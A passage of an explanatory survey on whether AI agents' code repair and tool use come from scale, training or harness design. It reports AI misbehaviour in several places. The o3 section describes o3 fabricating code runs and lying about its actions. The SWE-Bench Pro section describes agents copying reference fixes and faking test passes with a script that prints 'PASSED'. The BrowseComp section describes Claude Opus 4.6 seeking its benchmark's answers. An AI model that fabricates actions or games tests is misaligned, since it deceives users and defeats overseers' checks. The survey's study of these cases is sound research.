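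But reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, so the first repairs must have come from pretraining or from the supervised examples. Both are plausible sources. Feng and colleagues prepared those examples with a prompt that required every program to be runnable, so the model probably saw few crashes in them. However, the prompt also required failed attempts in the original reasoning to be kept, so the model had seen solutions that went wrong and changed course.

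Pretrained models also correct themselves in ordinary reasoning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that throughout pretraining, models could recognise a mistake when given faulty reasoning followed by the word "Wait". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found words such as "aha" and "wait" in the answers of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind a reasoning model famous for its "aha moment". These words were more common after reinforcement learning, but they didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a pretrained model with only 1.5 billion parameters also reflected on its own work, though much less often than a version with further training. *SRPO* (2025), however, reports little sign of checking or reflection early in reinforcement learning and a clear increase later, which could be a rare habit becoming more common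 rather than a new one starting.

ReTool's count of self-corrections can't show whether the model learned to correct itself during that training or already had the habit. Feng and colleagues looked for words such as "oops", "wait" and "correcting" between a failed program and the next one. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces "wait" back to pretraining and to example solutions used in later training, so a model may write the word out of habit. The count also misses any repair made without such words. The frequency peaked early in training and then fell, which the researchers attribute to the model writing better code and having less to correct. That's plausible, but an early peak would also be expected if the model already had the habit.

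### Does the model read the error?

A model that fixes its program on a second attempt may not have used the error message. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which wrote programs to control a simulated robot arm. After 252 programs failed, they gave the model up to five more attempts at each task. With no feedback, it recovered from 68.3% of the failures. It recovered from 85.3% with advice matched to the type of failure, such as an instruction to grasp an object before lifting it, and from 86.1% with advice meant for a different type of failure on the same task. The model seems to have benefited from general hints about the task rather than a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. The margins of error are several points wide, so matching the advice to the failure could still have a small benefit.

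Gehring and colleagues ran a similar check on their trained Llama models and got a different result. When they replaced the real test results with results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem, the models became much worse at repairing their programs, so they had been using the feedback. But when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of ten runs succeeded, the false feedback lowered the success rate only slightly, so a good part of the benefit still came from having more attempts. The two experiments also differ in important ways, since Aphale and Singh's model had no training in repair and their false feedback still contained useful advice about the right task.

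Feng and colleagues didn't report such a swap. In the `greedy` example, the model seems to have read the error message, since it supplied exactly the function that the message listed as missing, but this is one example that the researchers chose.

On this evidence, self-correction in ReTool is best described as a by-product of training, which amplified it more than created it. Training did not explicitly reward or demonstrate it, yet it became common enough to notice while the model's size stayed the same. It wasn't a surprise, because the researchers returned error messages hoping the model would use them. Nothing here suggests that scale was the cause. The models that Gehring and colleagues trained, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both learned to use feedback, and the smaller one went from losing 1.3 points with feedback to gaining 6.3.

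Further experiments could overturn this conclusion. Researchers could give the same training, interpreter and problems to models of many sizes, with several copies of each, and then show every model the same crashed programs. Self-correction would be scale-emergent if, at the end of training, the large models repaired the programs while the small ones still ignored the errors, and nothing in the small models' results hinted at the change. The case would be stronger if the large models did this before any reinforcement learning. If the pretrained model already repaired the programs as often as the trained one, self-correction would instead come from pretraining, and reinforcement learning would have added nothing to it. Both tests would need real error messages in some runs and swapped ones in others, to separate repairs from lucky second attempts.

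## Repairing software in a repository

Each HumanEval problem requires a model to write one new function. But much of a programmer's work is changing existing code, and an agent doing this has to find the fault among hundreds or thousands of files before it can write anything useful. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, a test of this skill with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Most of the evidence about how much coding agents' performance depends on their tools comes from SWE-bench or its successors.

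### From a bug report to a patch

Each task comes from an issue on GitHub, usually a bug report, that a project's programmers have already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It has to return a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. Software then applies the patch and runs tests that the agent never saw. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and catch patches that break something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

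One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The report complains that Django accepts usernames that end in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line. An agent would typically work like this:

1. It searches the repository for the code that checks usernames and finds a file called `validators.py`.
2. It reads the file and sees the pattern that every username must match, `^[\w.@+-]+$`. In Python the final `$` matches the end of the text, but it also matches just before a newline at the end.
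3. It replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end, in the two places where the pattern occurs.
4. It writes a short program that tries a username with a newline, checks that Django now rejects it, and runs the project's existing tests.

Django's own programmers made the same two-line change. An agent can do all of these steps with only a shell, because standard commands can search, print and edit files and run programs. It can also consult the version history if the benchmark leaves that in place. Developers therefore need to engineer very little, and researchers have spent several years finding out how much more is worth adding.

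### SWE-agent: commands designed for a model

The case for adding more came from Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*. They argued that language models are a new kind of computer user, and that they need software designed for them much as human programmers need a good code editor. In a plain shell, a search can return pages of irrelevant lines, and a command that edits a file gives no sign of whether the edit worked. Yang and colleagues kept the model fixed, mainly GPT-4 Turbo, and built a layer of commands on top of the shell:

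- The search commands return at most 50 results. If there are more, they return none and suggest a narrower search.
- The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time.
- The edit command replaces a range of lines and then displays the new version. A linter, a program that checks code for errors, rejects any edit that would leave the file broken.
- The harness cuts all but the last five tool results down to one line each.

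The SWE-agent paper tested its commands on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. When both prompts included a worked demonstration, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the tasks with these commands and 11.0% with a plain shell, a difference of 21 tasks. The paper's introduction gives a larger advantage, 10.7 points, because it compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had no demonstration and solved 7.3%.

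Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the interface at a time.

| Version of the interface | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| No worked demonstration | 16.3 |
| No special search commands | 15.7 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0 |
| All earlier tool results kept in full | 15.0 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| Search results appear one at a time | 12.0 |
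| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Plain shell | 11.0 |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the agent did no better than one with a plain shell, even though it still had the viewer and the search commands. A badly chosen tool could also be worse than none. When search results appeared one at a time, as in many editors made for people, the agent tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or its context window. One percentage point on this test is three tasks, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

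The linter mattered because a failed edit made later success less likely. GPT-4 Turbo made at least one faulty edit in 51.7% of its task attempts on the full benchmark. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance dropped to 57.2% after one failure.

On the tasks it solved, the agent always began by writing a program to reproduce the bug or by searching for the relevant code. From about the fifth step, it mostly alternated between editing code and running it. The harness did not enforce this order, but the prompt contained instructions and a demonstration, so this evidence does not show that the order was emergent.

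The gain from 11% to 18% clearly came from engineering, since the model was the same in both conditions, but the result applies to one generation of models. Yang and colleagues tuned the interface by studying GPT-4 Turbo's failures on a development set, and found that open models of the time, such as Llama 3, performed poorly as agents.

### An agent in a hundred lines

A year later, members of the same team asked how much of this was still necessary and built mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model only a shell. Each command runs independently, and the harness appends the result to the conversation. In the notes to Lieret and Jimenez (2026), *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, they write that as models have become more capable, much of the special interface "is not needed at all to build a useful agent". They report a score of more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified,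 a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite are different sets of tasks, so the 74% and the 18% can't be compared directly, but comparisons within one set show the same pattern. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenHands, a much more elaborate harness, reached 77.6% with Opus 4.5. Using the public leaderboard, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Beyond the Model* that OpenHands had led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

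Some agents built their own tools. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) starts with only a shell and develops its own harness while it works on a problem. The paper reports that the agent outperformed the best hand-designed agents on SWE-bench Verified and on the harder SWE-bench Pro. If that result holds up, a model could by then build, as needed, part of what Yang and colleagues had engineered by hand in 2024.

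Models' training changed as they grew, so their ability to repair software may not have emerged from scale alone. By 2025 developers were training models specifically for coding with tools, and Beam had such training too. The harness shrank as this training increased, so some of the engineering had probably moved from the interface into the model's parameters. Leaderboard scores can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of scale.

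SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard runs every model with the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, so that the scores reflect the models. The control is imperfect because the harness itself has changed. Version 1 extracted commands from ordinary text, while version 2 uses the models' tool-calling feature, and the benchmark's maintainers warn that results from the two aren't necessarily comparable.

### Why SWE-bench Verified scores are now history

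In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to faults in the tests and signs that models had seen the answers.

For the tests, OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

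- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in detail from the original. In one task the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. A patch that fixes the bug under any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the report didn't ask for. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other faults that the programmers happened to repair at the same time.
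- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Still, that is enough to make the highest scores meaningless. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and a model could hardly score much higher without guessing details that the reports left out.

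Some models apparently did know those details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later Django release. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, over as many as 15 turns per task, to see what they could recall. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details from the problem statements for certain tasks. Given only the identification number of the username task described above, Gemini 3 Flash recited the change from `$` to `\Z`. Because GPT-5 had the correct patches and could have given something away, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

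Memorization affects some of the comparisons above more than others. Comparing one model under two harnesses is fairly safe, because the model has memorized the same material in both cases. Comparing an older model with a newer one is less safe, because the newer one may have seen more of the answers in training. Memorization may also explain part of the shrinking gap between plain and elaborate harnesses, since a better search command helps little when a model already remembers which line to change.

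OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 longer tasks in several programming languages. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of these tasks and discarded 89 in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. In an earlier round of checks, one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks, and it solved only 237 of them when the researchers blocked GitHub. They also showed that an agent could pass without changing the code by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". The new version therefore blocks all network access except the connection to the model, and it grades each patch in a fresh copy of the repository. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks under these rules, so this benchmark, too, can measure little further improvement.

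### Plain and elaborate harnesses on newer tests

The finding that a shell is nearly enough has mostly held on other benchmarks. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a set of 53 tasks on software that runs AI models for many users, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and Opus 5 solved 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. These differences amount to one task for GPT-5.6 Sol and three for Opus 5, so the result is better evidence that the companies' harnesses don't help much than that they make the models perform worse.

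*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 58 chains of tasks. Four models each worked in three harnesses richer than mini-SWE-agent. None of the twelve combinations clearly beat the same model with mini-SWE-agent, and five were clearly worse. GLM-5.3-Flash broke existing tests in 36% to 62% of the chains in the richer harnesses, compared with 26% with mini-SWE-agent. Each combination attempted each chain only once, so the individual figures are rough.

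Hu and colleagues ran the most systematic test, with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models of varying strength in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness. On 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models, and its advantage shrank as the models improved. On ProgramBench, where the agent writes a whole repository, and GitTaskBench, where it uses existing repositories to carry out practical tasks, OpenCode instead helped the stronger models, because only they could use its extra features reliably.

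Hu and colleagues added five components one by one to mini-SWE-agent and tested each version on ProgramBench to see which ones mattered. The most consistent gains came from structured commands for handling files and from subagents, extra copies of the model, that were given a specific job such as comparing the program's output with the expected output. Compressing the conversation to save space sometimes hurt performance, as did subagents with general roles like "architecture design". All five components together added 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Repairing a single bug may be too small a job to need much support from a modern harness.

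*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a rough pattern that fits these results. A few basic parts, such as a shell, a way to read and write files, and a file of project notes, raise the success rate quickly. Further work on the harness mostly improves safety and convenience. The paper presents this as an intuition and suggests that the minimum set of parts will probably vary.

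### Six tool designs with the same abilities

The harnesses in these comparisons differ in many ways. OpenCode has more tools than mini-SWE-agent, uses different instructions and manages the conversation differently. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of tool design by building six sets of tools that let an agent do nearly the same things in different ways.

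| Design | What the model works with |
|---|---|
| Shell only | A plain shell |
| Simple commands | A shell, plus separate commands to search, view part of a file, replace a piece of text and create a file |
| Search in ordinary language | A shell, plus a tool that takes a question in words and returns relevant code |
| Hypothesis tracker | A shell, plus a tool for recording theories about the bug and how likely they are |
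| Scratchpad | A shell, plus a tool that accepts free-form notes |
| Python only | No shell; the model writes Python programs that do the reading, editing and testing |

Xu and colleagues took care to keep the agents' abilities equal. Commercial search tools of this kind often rely on a prepared index of the code, which would have given the agent new information, so the search tool in their study had a second copy of the same model search with ordinary shell commands. They also inspected 100 of the Python programs and found that 97 did things the shell-only agents could also do.

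The problems came from SWE-bench Live, a benchmark that tries to limit contamination by collecting recent issues. Xu and colleagues picked 25 of its 100 repositories at random and kept at most five issues from each, which gave 65 problems. Three models, Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted every problem ten times with each design, or 11,700 attempts in total.

For each model, the agents solved the problem in a broadly similar share of attempts across the six designs, but the designs differed in how reliably, how widely and how cheaply the agents worked.

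#### Reliability

To measure reliability, Xu and colleagues used pass^*k*, the chance that *k* attempts at the same problem all succeed. It is the strict counterpart of pass@*k*, the measure from the Codex work, which asks for only one success. If an agent solved a problem in *c* of *n* attempts, then

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C has the same meaning as in the formula for pass@*k*. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten has a pass^5 of 126/252, or 0.5, and a pass^9 of only 0.1.

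This measure can differ between two agents with the same ordinary success rate. Suppose one agent always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem in five attempts out of ten. Both succeed half the time, but averaged over the two problems, pass^5 is 0.5 for the first agent and 0.004 for the second.

The table gives the results for the weakest model and for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi K2.5 was close to Sonnet throughout.

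| Model and design | pass^5 | pass^7 | pass^9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B, shell only | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3Coder-30B, simple commands | 0.106 | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3Coder-30B, Python only | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shell only | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simple commands | 0.313 | 0.297 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Python only | 0.283 | 0.266 | 0.252 |

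The simple commands were the only design that improved reliability for all three models. The paper's headline improvement of up to 4.7 times comes from Qwen, whose pass^9 rose from 0.020 to 0.094. Over 65 problems, that is like going from always solving about one problem to always solving about six. For Sonnet, the simple commands raise the equivalent number from about 16 to about 18. When Xu and colleagues tripled the number of attempts, Qwen's pass^9 rose from 0.027 to 0.087, a smaller but still large gain of about 3.2 times.

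The likely reason is the one Yang and colleagues found in 2024. With only a shell, Qwen averaged 3.1 tool-use errors per attempt, while Kimi and Sonnet averaged about 0.5 or fewer. The simple commands cut Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 per attempt to 0.19, and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Its errors in naming files and other targets rose, perhaps because the stricter commands reported mistakes that the shell had not reported. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether fewer errors caused the better reliability.

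#### Exploration and cost

Searching in ordinary language led all three models to read a wider range of files from one attempt to the next. To see whether the extra reading was useful, Xu and colleagues counted a file as relevant if at least three successful attempts under every design had read it. The share of relevant files that the agent read rose from 40.6% to 45.2% for Qwen and from 57.8% to 64.3% for Sonnet, a relative gain of just over 11% for each. Kimi's relative gain was nearly 10%. The agents also read more irrelevant files, and their patches were much the same as before, so finding more of the relevant code evidently wasn't what they needed to produce better patches.

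Python saved the most work. It cut the average number of steps from 77 to 46 for Qwen, from 65 to 47 for Kimi and from 80 to 55 for Sonnet. The paper's headline savings of 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens are the best results among the three models. Python saves steps because one program can search, edit and test in a single step. The harness sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step, so halving the number of steps roughly halves what the model reads if the total amount of text stays the same. However, Qwen was less reliable with Python, and its pass^9 was almost zero.

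The simple commands had the opposite effect on cost for the stronger models. Kimi and Sonnet often packed several operations into one shell command, and the simple commands split these operations up, which raised the amount of text the models read by about 20%. The hypothesis tracker and the scratchpad changed very little. Agents mostly used the scratchpad to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway, and they rarely recorded more than one theory about a bug.

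Xu and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with Qwen and Kimi on other coding tasks, including new features and debugging. The results were mostly in the same direction, although Python increased Qwen's token use on debugging.

### What the six designs leave open

All three models had already been trained for coding and for work as agents. Xu and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, which suits their question of how to design tools for models that developers actually use. Because of this earlier training, the experiment can't show where the ability to repair software came from. Sonnet's success with a bare shell might come from pretraining on public code, from its size, or from reinforcement learning in an environment much like the one in the test, and any of these would produce the same result.

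The three models come from different companies and differ in training data and methods, so the drop in tool errors between Qwen and the other two doesn't show that errors disappear as models grow.

Training may have influenced which design performed best. The simple commands resemble the tools in OpenHands and Claude Code, which Xu and colleagues cite as examples of the design. A model trained with similar commands would handle them well because of that practice, and the design might then explain less of the result. Testing the models before post-training would help separate the two effects, but Xu and colleagues did not do this.

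## Combining tools over many steps

Repairing a bug takes many steps, but an agent can do nearly all of them in one shell. Other requests need several kinds of tool, and the result from one determines how to use the next. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's. The model can search for public data from utility companies, write a forecasting program, draw a graph and explain the result.

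OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025. Both are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they could call every tool in ChatGPT while reasoning. Search-R1 and ReTool did the same with one tool each. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes Deep Research as the first product for which OpenAI tuned o3 with tools, and the April release as an extension of that approach to general queries. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT.

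### Inspect, search, enlarge, search again

The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, a newsletter issue about agents, describes a demonstration video in which o3 had to analyse an image. The model recognised what was in the picture, searched the web for context, wrote its own code to enlarge a detail, searched again and answered. "No human laid out those steps," the newsletter adds. That is fair about the order of the steps, but OpenAI had supplied something at each one.

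| Step | What OpenAI supplied | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the image | The ability to take images as input | Knowledge of what such things look like |
| Search | A search tool, and instructions on using it | The decision to search, and the query |
| Enlarge a detail | A place to run Python, with the image stored in it | The choice of detail, and the program |
| Search again | Software that adds each result to the model's working | The judgement that the detail was worth looking up |

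The instructions in the second row may matter a lot. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, a review that collects early reactions, thezvi reports that the leaked standing instructions for the new models mostly described the tools and encouraged aggressive use of web search. Lambert noticed that o3 searched even when he hadn't switched search on. Training may have taught the model to do that, but the instructions alone could also have caused it.

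Users can supply part of the plan too. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got Mind-Blowing Computer Vision Powers Like In The Movies* describes another OpenAI demonstration, in which the user asked which bus stop a photo showed and how often the bus came. The model worked out the location, zoomed in on the sign, translated the text and answered after nearly three minutes. The user had also written "search the internet if needed!", so the idea of searching didn't come from the model alone.

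The enlarging step is the least familiar one, and Willison (2025) recorded it in more detail in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*. He gave o3 a photo taken at a bar in El Granada, a small California town, and asked it to guess the location. The model described the houses and plants, decided that a car's licence plate might confirm the state, and wrote a few lines of Python to crop the photo around the plate. The photo measured 3,456 by 4,608 pixels and the crop 900 by 800. Willison suspects that the model takes in images at quite a low resolution. If the software shrinks the longer side of every image to the same length, the plate would have been about five times larger in the cropped image the model received (4,608 divided by 900).

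The model repeated this about 25 times over nearly seven minutes. Its first guess, Cambria, was about 200 miles off, but its second was the right area. Willison thought 25 crops were excessive. Two Claude models had impressed him by guessing locations well without being able to zoom, so much of the skill probably lay in recognising the scenery. He later discovered that ChatGPT gave o3 the user's approximate location, which weakens this test, though o3 also gave convincing answers for photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires.

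### A plan that changed with the results

Neither Willison's run nor the two runs that OpenAI published with full logs included a web search. Still, one of the OpenAI runs, in which o3 solves a maze and draws the path in red, is the clearest evidence that the model chose its steps as it went. OpenAI's *图像思考* (2025), the Chinese edition of a post on reasoning with images, prints the log.

The model first tried to separate the black walls from what looked like a white background, but its program read every pixel as zero, as if the picture were completely black. It inspected the file's format, found that the background was transparent, and used the transparency values to tell paths from walls. It then found a gap 14 pixels wide in the top border and another in the bottom border, and ran a breadth-first search, which explores outwards one step at a time until it reaches the goal. The program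 excluded the outermost rows and columns so that the path could not go around the outside of the maze.

Someone writing a fixed procedure for mazes could easily have missed the transparent background. The log also contains a lot of wasted work. The model twice thickened the walls to see if this closed any gaps, but didn't use the result in its final program, and it restated the same plans several times. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025, English edition) lists redundant tool calls among the models' limitations. It also notes that a model may approach the same problem differently on different attempts, which would not happen if it were following a stored script.

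### Trained skill, unscripted order

In the release announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had used reinforcement learning to teach both models how to use tools and how to judge when a tool would help. Choosing a tool was therefore an engineered ability, as it was in OpenAI's first function-calling models, but o3 had to make that choice repeatedly within one task.

Others, quoted by Thezvi, described the same release differently. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, praised "emergent agentic tool use working seamlessly via scaling RL" (reinforcement learning). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the models' ability to use tools together had "somehow really surprised me".

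Wang credits the ability to more reinforcement learning, which is compatible with OpenAI's account if "emergent" means only that nobody wrote out the particular combinations. Altman's surprise is even weaker evidence of emergence. Wei and colleagues' definition would require a failed prediction, but Altman added that intellectually he had known it would happen, so he was describing what it was like to see the result.

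With five tools and ten calls, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, possible orders, even before counting the different queries and programs each call could contain. Developers can demonstrate only a tiny fraction of these, but they can reward whole attempts that end well, which makes the useful orders more common without anyone listing them. An order that nobody scripted isn't necessarily an emergent ability, because training may have rewarded it thousands of times. Nobody scripted most of the sentences that a language model writes either, and few people would call each one an emergent ability. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the training tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether those tasks included looking closely at a photo and then searching.

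There is little sign that the ability depended on model size. Given a Python interpreter, the smaller o4-mini solved 99.5% of the problems on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest in a single attempt, and o3 solved 98.4%. Both scores are too close to the maximum to rank the models, but they show that the smaller one could use the tool. OpenAI warned against comparing these results with those of models without tools, because having a computer makes the contest easier.

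Scale could also mean the amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that it had increased both the training computation and the amount of reasoning during use another tenfold, and that performance kept improving. It compared this to the steady gains its earlier GPT models had made from more pretraining. That sounds like a smooth trend rather than a threshold, although OpenAI was describing performance in general, not tool use specifically. Steady gains in each step could still have looked like a new ability to people who mostly saw finished answers, as in the ten-step example in the first section.

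Some users thought that less had changed than the reaction suggested. Mena Fleischman, whom thezvi quotes, likened o3 to its predecessor o1 with several pages of relevant search results added to each question. Fleischman thought a careful user could have got o1 to do the same work, but that nobody would have taken the trouble every time. On this account, the model could already do most of the reasoning, and training taught it to fetch information that users previously had to supply. Measuring how much of the reasoning was already there would require comparing o3 with and without its tool training, using the same tools and instructions.

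### Claims about tools that weren't there

Reinforcement learning may also have taught o3 habits that it used in the wrong situations. In April 2025, the AI research lab Transluce published findings from its tests of a pre-release version of o3, and Thezvi reprints the lab's summary. People and AI agents held more than 1,000 conversations with the model, which had no coding tool, and Transluce used its own software to find surprising behaviour in them.

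In 71 of the conversations, o3 claimed that it could run code on its own laptop, "outside of ChatGPT", and copy the numbers into its answer. Transluce also counted 352 instances in which o3 invented detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. When one user asked for a random prime number and then challenged the answer, o3 claimed to have checked the number with SymPy, a real Python package for mathematics, and displayed the program's output and running time. The number was divisible by 3. o3 then blamed a typing mistake and claimed that it had lost the original prime through a clipboard problem.

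These counts show that testers could bring out the behaviour repeatedly, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encountered it, because the conversations weren't a sample of ordinary use. Daniel Johnson, who worked on the investigation, also reported cases in which the summary of o3's reasoning included a plan to tell the truth, but o3 then made something up in its answer. So o3's lack of information about its tools can't explain every case.

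Transluce suggested two ways training could have produced this. First, rewarding only the final answer encourages guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. Second, pretending to run a program may help on some training tasks, because writing out what the program would do, line by line, can lead to the right answer without running it.

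Lambert guessed at a third explanation. If OpenAI rewarded successful tool calls, and its checking software occasionally accepted a fake call as real, the model would quickly have learned to make more fake calls. Pretraining could also have contributed, since people often write online that they ran code on their own machine, and a model that continues text in a human style may claim the same.

Transluce found that the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini also made such claims, and that OpenAI's reasoning models made them more often than its GPT models did. Lambert describes the first reasoning models as trained, roughly, to get mathematics and code right, and o3 as trained to do that and to use tools. If he is correct, training with tools can't be the whole cause, because the earlier models made such claims without it. Transluce's comparison suggests that the cause is instead the reinforcement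 learning that all the reasoning models shared, although they differ from the GPT models in other ways.

There is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning spread a behaviour beyond the setting where it was useful, but weaker evidence that o3's tool training in particular did so. The Beam model's needless follow-up questions are a clearer case, because Reflection AI knew what it had rewarded.

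Models can also deny abilities they have or actions they took. At the start of Willison's test, o3 wrote that it couldn't see images and would have to rely on the file's details, then described the photo a moment later. He also relays another user's report that o3 read a photo's location data and then lied about it, although the step was visible in its reasoning. A model's account of its own tools is therefore poor evidence of what it did. The harness's record is more reliable because the harness carries out every call. Lambert points out that developers could use this record in training to check whether each claimed action took place.

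### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

An agent that searches well may also find the answers to its own test. OpenAI noticed that o3, when it could browse, sometimes found exact answers online, for example in blog posts that reproduced sample problems. OpenAI blocked the sites where it had seen this happen and used another model to check every attempt. It marked an attempt wrong if the attempt relied on a page whose main purpose was to give the answer to that exact question, but allowed manuals, scholarly papers and reputable articles, even if they happened to contain the answer.

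In March 2026 Anthropic reported a more unusual version of the problem. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp's 1,266 hard search questions and found that 11 answers came from benchmark material rather than research. Nine of these were ordinary leakage, where the model came across an already public answer while searching. In the other two, the model searched for a long time without success, began to suspect that the question came from a test, and turned from the question to the benchmark.

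Anthropic reran the affected problems with the benchmark material blocked, and the score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions. Counting all 11 problems as wrong would have given about 85.9%, so the model seems to have solved most of them on the second try. The rerun doesn't correct for answers the model remembered from pretraining, which Fan and colleagues found to be a larger problem on this benchmark.

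Anthropic presented the pattern in the two unusual runs as new. Nobody seems to have deliberately taught it, so it fits the definition of a training by-product better than that of an engineered ability. It is more doubtful that the pattern is a new ability. Developers deliberately train models to search, read and use tools. Recognising that a question resembles a test item requires only familiarity with such questions, and text about AI benchmarks is common on the web. Earlier models probably had each of these skills, and the new part was their combination in a single run.

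A long search budget makes such a combination more likely to appear, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of abandoning the question for the benchmark. Over *n* steps the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*.

The chance of seeing the behaviour is about 0.5% in a run of 50 steps and about 18% in a run of 2,000. A researcher who ran only short tests would probably never see it, and would think it had emerged when the budget grew. The real chance per step probably isn't constant. After many failed searches, the model's context is full of evidence that ordinary methods don't work, which would make an unusual step more likely. Both of Anthropic's cases came after long, unsuccessful searches.

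Two runs out of 1,266 are too few to decide between these explanations. If earlier or smaller models did the same when given the same tools and an equally long budget, the budget would be the better explanation. If they never did, even with several attempts at each question, that would be some evidence of something new in Opus 4.6, although differences in training could still account for it.

Anthropic didn't regard the two runs as a failure of the model's values, because it had told the model to find the answer without restricting where it could look. In other tests in 2026, AI developers found that their agents had broken limits set for them. Opus 4.6 had no such limit on its search, so its runs are better evidence of how far it will go to complete a task than of whether it will break a rule.

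## How developers tell the sources apart

More runs could show whether Claude Opus 4.6 went looking for its own benchmark because of its training, its size or its long search budget, provided each run changed one thing and held the rest fixed. Developers have several tests that work this way. Most are inexpensive for the company that owns the model, but outsiders can't run some of them.

### Removing the tool

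Developers can measure how much of a score depends on a tool by switching the tool off and repeating the same questions. Schick and colleagues did this with Toolformer, and *LiveBrowseComp* did it with search agents. Across four benchmarks, the models in *LiveBrowseComp* answered an average of 38.9% of the questions without tools when allowed four attempts. Tools added only 5.8 points to MiniMax M2.5's score on Humanity's Last Exam, so that score mostly reflects what the model learned in training.

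Training with a tool can change a model in ways that remain after the tool is switched off. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model to answer questions about images, one with image tools and one without. Both versions started from the same saved copy of the model and used the same data. For the version trained with tools, the gap between its accuracy with and without them peaked at 6.4 points early in training and then shrank to 3.6. Cui and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to do part of the tools' work itself.

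One test used questions that the untrained model got wrong but could answer with a tool's help. On at most about 19% of these questions, the tool-trained model succeeded without tools while the version trained without them failed. The rate was that high only when the detail in question was still visible in the reduced image the model receives. Otherwise it was about 2%, which is no more than noise. Switching off the tools only after training would attribute 3.6 points to them and miss what they had contributed to training.

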